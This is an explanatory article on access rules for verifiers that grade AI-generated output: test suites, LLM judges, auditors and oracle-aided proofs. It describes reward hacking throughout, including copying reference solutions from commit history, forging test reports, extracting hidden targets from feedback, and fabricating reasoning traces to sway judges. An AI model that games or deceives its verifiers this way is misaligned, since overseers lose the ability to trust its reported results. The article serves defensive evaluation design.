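# Verifier Access Rules and Privilege Audits for Checking AI-Generated Outputs

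## What an oracle-style check is and who may see what

A verifier access rule states in writing what each party to a check on AI-generated output may read, write, run or query. A privilege audit tests whether each party can access only what the rule allows. Both are needed because one AI system now commonly produces something, such as a program, a legal memo or a video clip, and a second system returns a verdict on it. Developers use these verdicts to rank models and directly as the reward in training. A verdict is poor evidence if the first system had read the answer key, or if the second relied on the first one's own claim of success.

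*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) follows one task from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering jobs. A coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands in a software project, must extend ABS, a small scripting language, so that a program can take every second letter of "abcdef" and get "ace". The agent edits the source code of the ABS interpreter and submits its changes as a patch. A hidden test suite runs the patched interpreter on a list of expressions and compares the results with stored values. Suppose that an LLM judge, a large language model used as a verifier, then reads the patch and decides whether it adds the feature.

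The agent here is the generator, known as the prover in the theory of interactive proofs. The test suite and the judge are both verifiers. The stored value "ace" is privileged, meaning the verifier holds it and the generator must not see it. An agent that sees it can write "ace" straight into the code instead of implementing the feature. If a verifier accepts that patch, the result is a false positive, and the agent has committed reward hacking, which means winning approval without doing the intended task.

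An oracle-style check takes the generator's output and returns only a verdict or a score. A hidden test suite is a clear example. An LLM judge also counts, as long as the generator doesn't receive the judge's written reasons.

### Two meanings of "oracle"

In software engineering, an oracle is the part of a test that decides whether an output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false". To judge that output correct, the oracle must already have the information that 1900 was not a leap year. For most real programs, nobody has the correct outputs in advance, and the difficulty of determining them is called the oracle problem.

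A verdict's authority may come from a written specification, an older version of the program, or a person. Mughal and Bilal distinguish this source of authority from the mechanism that computes pass or fail. "LLM-as-a-judge" refers only to a mechanism, since the judge may rely on a specification or only on what the model learned in training. Just over half of the studies Mughal and Bilal reviewed reached verdicts with no specification at all. There may also be no single right answer. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls the usual assumption of a single true oracle unreasonable, since one engineer's idea of correct behaviour may differ from another's.

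An unreliable source of correct answers can spoil a result even when nothing leaks. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, had models write tests for programming-contest problems and took the output of one accepted program as the correct answer. By this measure, mutated tests caught 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points more of the faulty programs than unmutated tests did. The researchers then ran the same tests on the other accepted programs and discarded every test on which those programs failed or disagreed. The gain fell to between −1.5 and 2.2 points. Most of the discarded inputs were not allowed by the problem statement, but the single reference program had run them anyway. Access rules would not have prevented this error, because they protect a source of answers without making it correct.

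In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers any instance of some problem in a single step, even if no computer could solve that problem. Theorists treat it as correct by definition and ignore how it works, which lets them prove things about the abstract machines that query it. A hidden test suite looks similar from the outside, but it is an oracle in the software engineer's sense. It can be wrong, and it is stored on a disk, where a careless setting can expose it to the program it is meant to grade.

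Below, "oracle" means any source of answers that a party queries without looking inside, such as a test suite, a laboratory measurement or a human judgment. Houlamy and colleagues use the word only for the trusted program that holds the expected answers and gives the verdict.

### Four flows

An access rule for such a check has to govern four flows of information. The verifier receives task material and content that the generator controls, while the generator may receive privileged material and the verifier's verdicts. Banning any of these flows outright would block harmless instances, some of which the check needs in order to run.

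The judge of the ABS patch needs the task description to know what the patch was supposed to do. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) gives its judge the public description and a record of what the program did when run, but withholds the patch, the tests and any reference solution. Telling a judge what is at stake can do harm. *Context Over Content* (2026) told three LLM judges what would follow from their verdicts, such as the retraining or decommissioning of the model under review, and in 58 of 72 comparisons the verdicts either stayed the same or became more lenient. Naming the author can also do harm. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) found that it shifted judges' scores significantly on geopolitically sensitive questions, though hardly at all on factual ones.

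The verifier must see the generator's patch to review it, but the rules must settle what else from the generator it sees. *Trust but Verify* (2026) gives the verifier the generator's answer and a structured justification, but not its reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its final output. Xu (2026), in *Don't Read the Log*, measured how misleading text can affect a verifier's judgment, using 109 generated video clips. In 59 of them, an event the prompt had asked for was missing (a woman picks up a mug but never drinks). Without any text, three judges built on open-weight models accepted 7 to 19% of the failed clips. When the same frames came with a log that reported success, they accepted 78 to 90%. Leading closed models changed little; GPT-5.4-mini went from 12% to 14%. In the ABS example, the equivalent would be a note in the patch saying that all tests pass.

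When privileged material reaches the generator, the result is often plain cheating. IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that it got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the reference solutions from the project's commit history. Exposing the grading code usually does less harm. Houlamy and colleagues allow theirs to be public, provided that the expected answers and a random seed stay secret, since an agent that knows how the grader compares two strings still has to produce the right one.

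A developer who tells an agent once that its patch failed reveals a single bit, but repeated verdicts can reveal more. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites EdgeBench, whose builders saw agents reconstruct hidden targets from the feedback they received. Designers differ on how much feedback to give. *AutoOnboarder* (2026), a system in which one agent trains another, keeps the true answers on a separate virtual machine and returns a softened score with comments on each case, while Houlamy and colleagues send the agent nothing.

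*Parthenon Law* (2026), a framework for legal agents, writes its access rule as a table of what each role receives and what it does not. In the same form, a rule for the ABS patch might read:

| Party | May see | Closed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Task description, source code, results of its own tests | Hidden tests, stored values, the judge's prompt, verdicts |
| Program that runs the patch | The patch, the current test inputs | Stored values, the network |
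| Program that compares results | Returned values, stored values | Any claim by the patched code that it passed |
| LLM judge | Task description, the patch | The agent's reasoning trace, its name, the use of the verdict |

Parts of this access rule are debatable, especially the judge's row. The rule also states only what access is intended. A party's effective access is what it can actually reach, and an access leak is any route by which information or influence crosses a boundary that the rule closes.

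### Least privilege, and two limits on the verifier

Such tables follow a principle from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. They also recommended starting from no access and listing what is permitted, because someone wrongly locked out soon complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets someone in and may go unnoticed in normal use. For the ABS judge, this means starting with no access, then adding the task description and the patch because the judge cannot work without them.

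Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguished the unauthorized release of information from its unauthorized modification, and observed that an intruder can alter data without seeing it. A verifier likewise needs one limit on what it may read and another on what may influence it.

SWE-bench shows why limiting what a verifier can read is not enough. Wang and colleagues describe how one extra file in a submitted patch could turn every reported test result into a pass. This was possible because the verdict depended on a report written by the generator's own code. The verifier had read nothing forbidden, since it had to load the patch to test it. Houlamy and colleagues prevent this by splitting the work between two programs. One runs the patch and returns raw values. The other, which the patch cannot reach, compares those values with the stored answers, so a forged report of success has no effect.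 Houlamy and colleagues also learned from one of their own converted tasks that even honest-looking values need bounds. A number supplied by the submission determined how much memory the grader set aside, and a huge one could have exhausted the machine.

Limiting the generator's influence is not enough either. Judges became more lenient after the people running the check told them about retraining. The generator had no part in this, so only a limit on what the judge reads would have helped.

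Ideally, adding text to the video frames would not change the judge's verdict on a visual requirement, which Xu writes as J(r; v, τ, n, s) = J(r; v). Here J is the verdict, r the requirement, v the frames, τ the log, n the narration and s the on-screen text. Even when instructed to use only the frames, the three open-weight judges accepted 41 to 63% of the failed clips when the log reported success. Withholding the log ensures that it cannot affect the verdict, whichever model is the judge. Xu therefore prefers "least-privilege judging", in which the judge receives only the type of evidence that can settle the requirement, over a better prompt or a stronger judge.

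### Drift and search

A generator can learn to exploit a leak without anyone looking for one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train reasoning models, a program checks each output and training makes the accepted kinds more frequent, including any that happen to exploit a gap in the check. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) tested whether models could find a general rule, such as that trains carrying red cars go east. Models trained this way, including GPT-5, tended to list the answer for each train instead, which satisfied a verifier that checked only the answers. Models without such training, such as GPT-4.5, did not.

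Researchers disagree about how much of this the training itself causes. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one camp that thinks training is robust to verifier errors and any hacking comes from the base model, and another that thinks training amplifies the hacking. In the paper's own experiments, much depended on how widely a shortcut applied. All prompts update the same model, so many prompts can reinforce the same shortcut, and giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed the effect. The direction of the drift still depended on the size of the training steps, so neither camp is simply right.

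A leak can corrupt results even without training or a dishonest step. Xu simulated a repair loop in which an LLM planner always regenerated any clip the judge rejected. The judge eventually passed every clip, but only 28% were good by human labels. The log had led the judge to accept 72% of the failed clips before the planner repaired anything.

An outside attacker, such as a person seeking a leaderboard place or a model told to get past the verifier, is a different case. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) asked three frontier models to look for exploits in 1,860 tasks without showing them the verifiers' code. The models succeeded on 22% of the tasks. Houlamy and colleagues assume an even better-informed attacker, who knows everything about the grading except the hidden data and the randomness.

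Capable agents make the distinction harder to draw because they sometimes search unprompted. Wang and colleagues cite tests by the evaluation group METR in which o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked the reward in more than 30% of runs. Those models are now old, and Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat. Shao and colleagues offer a useful scale for single runs, based on whether the agent ignored the leak, met it passively, actively used it or engineered around it. An agent that opens a hidden file but doesn't use it has not inflated its score.

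Drift can only amplify leaks that ordinary outputs happen to trigger, so examining ordinary runs closely has a fair chance of finding them. Finding no leaks this way is weak evidence that the check would withstand an attacker, who will try things that no ordinary run does.

### What the literature calls it

"Privilege audit" is not a settled term. Much the same work is also called an information barrier, verifier separation, an exposure audit or a trust-boundary audit, among other names. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) uses "information boundaries" for the separation between the agents that write its tests and those that write its reference solutions, and *AutoOnboarder* and *Parthenon Law* use the same phrase. *BenchShield* (2026) uses the term reward integrity. *Reliable LLM-Generated Programs for High-Energy Physics Experiments through Graph-Grounded Software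 Knowledge* (2026) uses "evaluation isolation" for both a policy that keeps the generator away from the reference answers and a check of the completed runs, which found no breach.

The name of a check does not reliably show whether it is an access rule or a test of that rule. The table in *Parthenon Law* is a rule. *OpenSkill* (2026), a system whose agents write their own practice tests, has an "Information Isolation Audit" that is a test. Among other things, it checks which inputs the code accepts and which folders the container can reach, then searches the records of the agents' runs for references to the real test files. The search found no such references.

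## Deciding what the verifier may see

Saltzer and Schroeder advise starting from no access, but deciding what to add is harder. A developer setting up the judge for the ABS patch could give it the task description, the interpreter's source code, a correct patch written by a person, the agent's reasoning trace, the agent's name or an earlier judge's verdict. Several of these can shift the verdict for reasons unrelated to the patch, even though they all look useful. A correct answer can help or harm depending on the task.

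### Source material

The broadest evidence comes from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), whose authors work at the company Hosho. They used seven public benchmarks and varied only what the judge saw. A "blind" judge saw an output without the material the output had to respect, such as a retrieved passage, a news article or a set of instructions. An "informed" judge was the same model with the same prompt plus that material.

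In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The AI assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they did not give a cost. The informed judge flagged this answer because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The blind judge read the answer three times and found nothing wrong, because it was fluent and cautious and the error could not be detected from the answer alone.

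The clearest numbers come from a test on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive judge, costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest, but Claude without the document did far worse than Gemini with it. Kumar and colleagues add that three similar scores do not prove a limit, since a model with more knowledge of its own might do better without the document.

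The source has to match the item being checked. When the judge received a source of the same length from another item, it raised 20.9 false alarms (complaints about correct text) per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. Irrelevant material did much less damage when the right source was also there. Placing the right source among ten unrelated documents lowered recall, the share of real errors that the judge finds, by about 5 points.

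The judge may not need the whole source either. In a test on 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues gave it only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text, and it kept 98% of its recall. But false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed the target the researchers had set in advance. Numbering the sentences of the full source and requiring a citation for every complaint reduced false alarms to 2.88, with almost no loss of recall.

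Code judges can work similarly. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) gives its verifier the patch, the changed locations, and the results of compilation and designated public tests, and labels each item so the verifier can cite it. For ABS, this suggests giving the judge the functions that the patch changes and the code that calls them, rather than the whole repository.

Showing the judge the source text does not always help. It lowered the judge's recall by 7 to 11 points on translations out of English, and it barely helped on summaries of long documents (0.689 to 0.700). Kumar and colleagues suspect the judge could not use such a long text.

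### The task and its constraints

A judge without access to the requirements can make results worse than having no judge, at least when a system acts on its feedback. Kumar and colleagues tested this with a repair loop. A model wrote a response, a judge listed its faults, the model revised it, and a program or answer key scored the revision. They ran the loop on IFEval, whose instructions contain constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit; on factual questions from HaluEval; and on arithmetic problems from GSM8K.

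| After one round of revision | IFEval: constraints met | HaluEval: answers correct | GSM8K: solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No report, only "revise" | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Report from the scoring program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, revisions based on the blind judge's reports made about as many repairs as revisions prompted only by an instruction to revise (90 against 98), but they broke 331 constraints instead of 56. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of those 331, and the rest broke as side effects of other edits. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of constraints met kept falling over three rounds, from 85% to 68%.

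That blind judge saw neither the request nor the constraints, and few deployed judges are given so little information. In a more realistic version, the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints, as if they were in a system prompt it never received. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 points. The other two benchmarks give weaker support. On HaluEval, the blind judge's reports were not clearly more harmful than just asking for a revision, and on GSM8K, asking for a revision without feedback was the worst option. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also lowered all three scores when blind, and raised all three when informed. The harm from blind feedback therefore looks fairly robust, while the benefit of informed feedback depends on the judge.

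For the ABS patch, the judge should receive every constraint the agent received, including any coding rules from the system prompt. A list of what counts as a fault also helps. In the test on 166 answers, such a list removed 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer, while the gain in errors found came from the source. Kumar and colleagues identified these separate effects after their original, broader prediction had failed.

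Showing the verifier a question without its source can be worse than showing it neither. On HaluEval, the blind judge wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it didn't. The judge may have used the question to form its own answer and graded against that, but this explanation is a guess because the two prompts also differed in wording.

### Reference answers

Many developers already hold a correct answer for each task, and it is tempting to hand it to the judge. On news summaries this went badly. With the article in view, the judge's balanced accuracy rose from 0.565 to 0.769, because it wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences instead of 80%. Then Kumar and colleagues added a good summary written by a person. The judge went back to flagging 70% of correct sentences, and 82% of the precision that the article had bought was gone. (Precision is the share of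 complaints that point at a real error.)

Their explanation is that two good summaries of one article can mention different facts. A judge that compares a summary with a reference summary seems to treat true sentences missing from the reference as unsupported, even though the article supports them.

On questions with one correct answer, the result reversed. A judge with only the reference answer scored 0.919, against 0.852 with the supporting knowledge. Part of that advantage arises because a correct answer repeats the reference. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a reference in this narrower way. Its judge receives the problem, the correct answer and the model's final response, and is told to treat the correct answer as authoritative and to use the problem only to understand what the answer means.

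The ABS task contains both cases. Taking every second letter of "abcdef" has one correct result, so a program can check it by comparing strings, without an LLM. The patch can be written correctly in many ways, so a judge given a reference patch would probably flag harmless differences.

Kumar and colleagues treat the judge as a regulator, in the sense of W. Ross Ashby's cybernetics. Before running the experiments, they wrote down 83 testable predictions, most of them drawn from that theory. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met their target and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the quantitative predictions failed. They report all of this, but they recorded the predictions in a private repository with no outside timestamp, so readers have to trust that the predictions came before the experiments.

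Scoring is another weakness, because in several experiments a small language model decided whether a complaint matched an error that people had marked. In one large comparison, giving the verifier the source raised recall by 26 points under this lenient rule but lowered it by 3 points under a stricter one. The results for news summaries and for the 11% of the source depend on the lenient rule, but those for the 1,100 labelled claims and the IFEval repair loop do not, so they are the best evidence in the paper.

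### Reading the draft too early

A verifier has to read the output eventually, but it may do better if it first works out what it expects. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, write questions to check the draft, answer them and then revise. Language models tend to repeat what is already in their context, so a model that can see a wrong date in its draft while answering "When did the war begin?" is likely to give the same wrong date again.

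The researchers therefore compared having the model answer the questions with the draft in view against having it answer each one in a separate prompt without the draft. They used Llama 65B to write short biographies and measured the percentage of facts that an automatic fact-checker could support. The original drafts scored 55.9. Checking with the draft in view raised the score to 60.8, and checking without it raised the score to 63.7. Adding a step that compared each independent answer with the draft raised it to 71.4.

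Hiding the draft accounts for only about 3 points of the rise from 55.9 to 71.4, although *Blind Oracle*, an online guide to designing verifiers, cites the whole rise as support for hiding it. The largest single gain, nearly 8 points, came from a step that read the draft and the independent answers side by side. These results favour having the verifier form its expectations before it opens the draft.

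The procedure in *Blind Oracle* does follow that order. One function derives the expected result and cannot accept the draft as an input. A second extracts the actual result from the draft, and a fixed rule compares the two. This works only if someone can derive the expected result independently, as the guide acknowledges. It would suit a question about the letters in "abcdef" but not a judgment about whether the new code is easy to maintain. The ABS judge can still use a looser version by writing down what the feature must do, including awkward cases such as an empty string, before it opens the patch.

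### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace can explain why an agent clicked a button or changed a file, but it also gives the generator a way to persuade the verifier. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how persuasive such traces can be by having a model rewrite the reasoning in 800 recorded runs of web agents, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. In one run, the agent had to book a hotel from March 30 but clicked March 31. The judge correctly marked the run as a failure. Given a rewritten trace in which the agent claimed to have selected March 30, the judge marked the run as a success, although the wrong click was still in the record.

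Across nine judges, a more confident tone alone typically raised the false positive rate, the share of failed runs the judge accepted, by 5 to 10 points. Invented progress raised it by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. The paper's headline figure of "up to 90%" is a relative increase, which for GPT-4o means the rate nearly doubled, from about 29% to 56%. Stronger judges of the time were less affected. The rate for o4-mini rose by 7.5 points, or by 3 when it was warned not to trust the agent's reasoning. With the same warning, GPT-4o's rate still rose by 18 points.

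All nine judges are now old models, and a false log barely affected the leading closed models in Xu's video experiment. A developer using a current model might reasonably expect a smaller effect, but would have to test for it.

Withholding the trace can also make a verifier miss real successes. When the researchers removed the original, unaltered reasoning, many judges recognised fewer of the successful runs, and o4-mini's recall of successes fell by about 13 points. A list of clicks is hard to follow without knowing what each click was for. A patch is easier to read by itself, so the loss may be smaller for code, but *Gaming the Judge* covered only web tasks.

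Traces can also show how a model reached its answer. A patch that an agent copied from the project's commit history, as IQuest-Coder-V1 did, may be identical to one it worked out itself, and only a record of the run can show the difference. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) separates describing the model's method from grading its answer. An ordinary program checks whether the answer is correct, and an LLM judge reads the model's scratchpad and reports how the model got there, such as which algorithm it named, quoting word for word where possible. A misleading scratchpad could distort the judge's report, but it could not change the grade.

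This also seems the best arrangement for ABS. The judge decides on the patch without seeing the trace, and someone else reads the trace to find out how the agent produced the patch.

### Authorship and self-review

Knowing who wrote a patch can affect the judge's verdict, even though authorship is not evidence of whether the patch works. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, cite an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which agreement with the same text dropped from 95% to 15% when its stated source changed.

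Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*. They added 11 kinds of potentially biasing content to good answers, including claims about who wrote them, and found that six judges generally gave the altered answers lower scores. They describe this as robustness. Lower scores were sometimes deserved, since some additions, such as factual errors, made the answers worse. But a judge that marks an answer down because of its label is still reacting to the label. The developer can remove the name without depriving the judge of useful information.

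Removing the name is not enough when a model reviews its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to fix software issues from SWE-bench and then rate their own patches. The models gave their ratings either in the conversation that had produced the patch or in a new one where the patch was part of the user's message. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated patches that passed the tests from those that failed. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one.

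The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated its patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so in the next turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for bad patches. In one security test, models became five times as likely to approve a patch that implemented a malicious instruction planted in the code. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

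Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference, usually less than half a point out of ten. The effect came from the patch appearing in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, and it largely disappeared when another model had written the patch. Testing a judge on a fixed set of other models' patches can therefore mislead developers, because the judge may do very well on those and worse on its own.

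Khullar and colleagues consider the problem fairly easy to avoid by moving the patch into a new context. That should restore the ratings, but it may not make the model much better at finding errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a new session scored 28.6% on F1, which combines precision and recall. This was not significantly different from the 27.1% for a single review in the original session, but it was clearly better than the 21.7% for a second review there. The first version of the paper claimed a wider advantage. Song withdrew that claim after finding that the records of one run could not be verified and that the advantage over a single self-review came from the first run alone.

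A new session is easy to start, so it is worth using one for the ABS judge anyway. A judge from a different model family is safer still, because models can identify their own unlabelled writing and tend to rate it higher.

### Earlier verdicts

Showing the judge an earlier score can help if the score is for a different answer. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) shows the judge a scored answer to a different question from the same category, aiming to keep its scale consistent across questions. Showing a score for the answer under review is riskier because it gives the judge the conclusion it is supposed to reach independently.

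Kapetanovic and colleagues tested that case with 20 fixed texts and eight models, which scored each text from 0 to 5. In some runs, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave its previous score. The researchers had drawn that score at random from below the passing mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average in these runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell most, by 0.7 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B's scores hardly changed.

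For GPT-4.1, including an earlier failing score in the prompt mattered more than whether that score was 1 or 3. The prompt also gave an attempt number, which may have caused part of the effect. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the extra information reduced the effect in the test that tried them. In a separate experiment on a company's labelled data, showing the earlier label prevented 48% of error corrections and changed about 10% of correct judgments to a wrong label.

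The effect was weakest for code review, at about 0.05 points on average, so an earlier score might do little harm to the ABS judge. Withholding it still makes sense, because a developer usually asks for a second verdict to get an independent one, and a judge that has seen the first can't give that. Public test results are different because they record what the code did, and the judge can check them against the patch.

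### A precedent in clinical trials

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In many trials, the person who assesses whether a patient has improved does not know which treatment the patient received. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies of whether such blinding changes results. The most direct comparisons came from 83 trials that each used both blinded and unblinded assessments. Assessors who knew the treatment made it look about 14% better, measured by the odds ratio. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate.

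Blinding does not always change results. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that blinding the assessor made almost no difference when objective and subjective outcomes were pooled, though one study found a large exaggeration for subjective yes-or-no outcomes. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found no difference in side effects across 858 trials, even for subjective ones.

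On balance, blinding seems to matter most where the assessor has room for interpretation. By analogy, it should matter little for a program that compares two strings and more for an LLM that decides whether a patch is good enough. The trials also suggest deciding early what the verifier may see. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no analysis can reliably remove bias once it has entered the results.

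### An access matrix for the ABS patch

The matrix below extends the earlier access rule to an auditor, a person or program that checks afterwards whether the rule was followed and how the agent produced its patch. The auditor can read almost everything because it has no vote on the patch, but it should not be able to change what it reads. It needs the judge's complete input because the judge's written reasons may omit something that influenced its verdict. It may also regrade a sample of patches to check the judge, and should do so before seeing the judge's verdicts.

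The test runner still only runs the patch, and a separate program checks the results. The judge now receives somewhat more than under the earlier rule, because the evidence on source material favours showing it the relevant code.

| Item | Generator | Test runner | LLM judge | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description and all constraints | Yes | No: it only runs code | Yes | Yes |
| ABS source code | Yes | Yes | Relevant parts only: unrelated text can lower recall | Yes |
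| The patch | Yes | Yes | Yes, after it has noted what the feature must do | Yes |
| Build and public test results | Yes | Yes | Yes, as recorded by the test runner, not the agent | Yes |
| Hidden test inputs | No: it could write code that handles only those inputs | Current input only: the patch could read the others | No: it runs no tests | Yes |
| Stored values | No: it could copy "ace" into the code | No: the patch could read them | No: the comparison program already checks them | Yes |
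| Reference patch | No: it could copy the solution | No: it runs only the submitted patch | No: it may treat harmless differences as faults | Yes |
| Reasoning trace | Yes | No: it only runs code | No: the trace may claim success that the patch does not support | Yes |
| Record of the agent's commands | Yes | No: it only runs code | No: how the agent worked is a matter for the auditor | Yes |
| Agent's name | Yes | No: it only runs code | No: the name can shift the score and has no bearing on the patch | Yes |
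| Judge's prompt | No: it could write comments in the patch to suit the prompt | No: it only runs code | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier verdicts on the patch | No: repeated verdicts can reveal the hidden tests | No: it only runs code | No: they can pull the new verdict towards the old one | After its own regrading: they could influence its grades |
| What the verdict will be used for | No: it has no bearing on the feature | No: it only runs code | No: knowing the stakes can make it lenient | Yes |

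## What is proved about checks that query an outside judge

The advice so far about what a judge should see is based on experiments with particular models. Cryptographers have proved general results about a related situation, in which the verifier depends on an outside judge or measurement. The verifier can sometimes ask only a few questions, or may have to check a result without seeing the data behind it.

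*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes a long legal contract. Only a person can decide whether a passage is acceptable, and paying a lawyer to read the whole contract costs too much for a single training label. The procedure is simply to show the lawyer each passage and approve the contract if the lawyer accepts them all.

Theorists call this an oracle-aided computation. It consists of a public procedure D, an oracle f that D may query, and an input x. The statement D^f(x) = 1 means that D accepts x when f answers its queries. Here x is the contract and f is the lawyer's judgment. The generator and the verifier can both query f. The generator claims that D^f(x) = 1, and the verifier must accept or reject the claim.

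A useful protocol must be complete and sound. It is complete if an honest generator can almost always convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound if a cheating generator has only a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Some protocols are sound even against a generator with unlimited computing power, while others are sound only against a generator that cannot break the cryptography they use.

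### One changed answer

Suppose the contract has 1,000 passages and the lawyer would reject exactly one. The generator submits a record of the whole procedure in which the lawyer's answer for that passage is falsely given as "acceptable". Every other answer is true, and D does approve the contract when it runs on this record. The verifier can detect the change only by asking the lawyer about that passage, which Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) describe as the fundamental obstacle in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*. If the verifier asks about 44 passages chosen at random, it catches the false answer 4.4% of the time. To catch it 99% of the time, it would have to ask about 990.

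Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem avoids this for a very wide class of ordinary computations by rewriting them as statements about polynomials. A false statement about a polynomial is false at nearly every point, so the verifier can expose it by testing a random point. The method fails with an oracle, because the verifier would need the lawyer's opinion on points that do not correspond to any passage.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, considered an oracle whose answers are random, so some answers can't be used to predict the others. They proved that for some computations that take t steps, no sound protocol lets the verifier ask a number of questions that grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the protocol has several rounds and a cheating prover has limited computing power. Checking with fewer questions in general therefore requires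 a further assumption.

### Ways round the obstacle

Chen and colleagues assume that the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A cheat must therefore falsify more than that fraction to change the result. If it must falsify at least 10% of the 1,000 answers, each random check has at most a 90% chance of finding a true one. The chance that t checks all miss is about (1 − ε)^t, and 0.9^44 is about 0.01, so 44 checks catch the cheat about 99% of the time. This number doesn't depend on the total number of answers, so 44 checks would also be enough for a million. If falsifying 1% of the answers could change the result, the verifier would need about 460 checks for the same chance of catching the cheat.

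The contract is not robust, since one false answer changes the outcome. It would still not be robust with the redundancy Chen and colleagues suggest, such as asking several people and taking the majority. With three lawyers per passage, falsifying two of the 3,000 answers, or 0.07%, still gets the bad passage approved. A claim that at least 80% of the passages are acceptable is easier to check. If the true figure is 70%, the generator has to falsify 100 of the 1,000 answers to pass. Robustness is therefore much easier to achieve for scores and majority votes than for all-or-nothing requirements, such as passing every hidden test.

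Spot checks also depend on an access rule. If the generator knew which 44 answers the verifier would check, it could report those truthfully and lie about the others. In the most efficient of Chen and colleagues' protocols for robust computations, the generator first sends a cryptographic hash of its record, a short fingerprint that prevents it from changing any entry later without detection. It then proves that D accepts when run on the record, and the verifier chooses which entries to open only after that. The protocol also has to account for false questions, since a generator could ask about a harmless passage and record the answer as if it were about the bad one.

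Goldwasser and Kalai achieve something similar with a single message from the generator. The verifier holds a secret key that conceals which answers it will check, so the key counts as privileged material here. They also prove that some such concealment is hard to avoid. If anyone can run the verifier, it makes no random choices, its public setup data is short, and it asks far fewer questions than D, then a cheating generator can defeat it even when D takes a majority vote, which is about as robust as a procedure can be.

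#### Rewinding the generator

A developer can save an AI model's state and restore it later. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this in place of the hash. Once the generator has settled on its record, the verifier takes a snapshot and asks for answer 17. It then restores the snapshot, asks for answer 402, and so on. The generator has no access to the verifier's other questions, so each reply can depend only on the question at hand, which binds the generator as firmly as a written list of answers would.

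The method still needs a robust computation, but it requires no cryptography and is sound against a cheat with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage because cryptography rests on unproven assumptions, which AI is putting under increasing scrutiny. They cite AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are.

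Soundness fails if the generator can store anything that the verifier does not rewind. For example, a coding agent that can write to a shared folder or message another agent could leave itself a note about earlier questions. The snapshot used for rewinding has to cover everything the agent can write to, which is easier for a model without tools than for an agent with network access.

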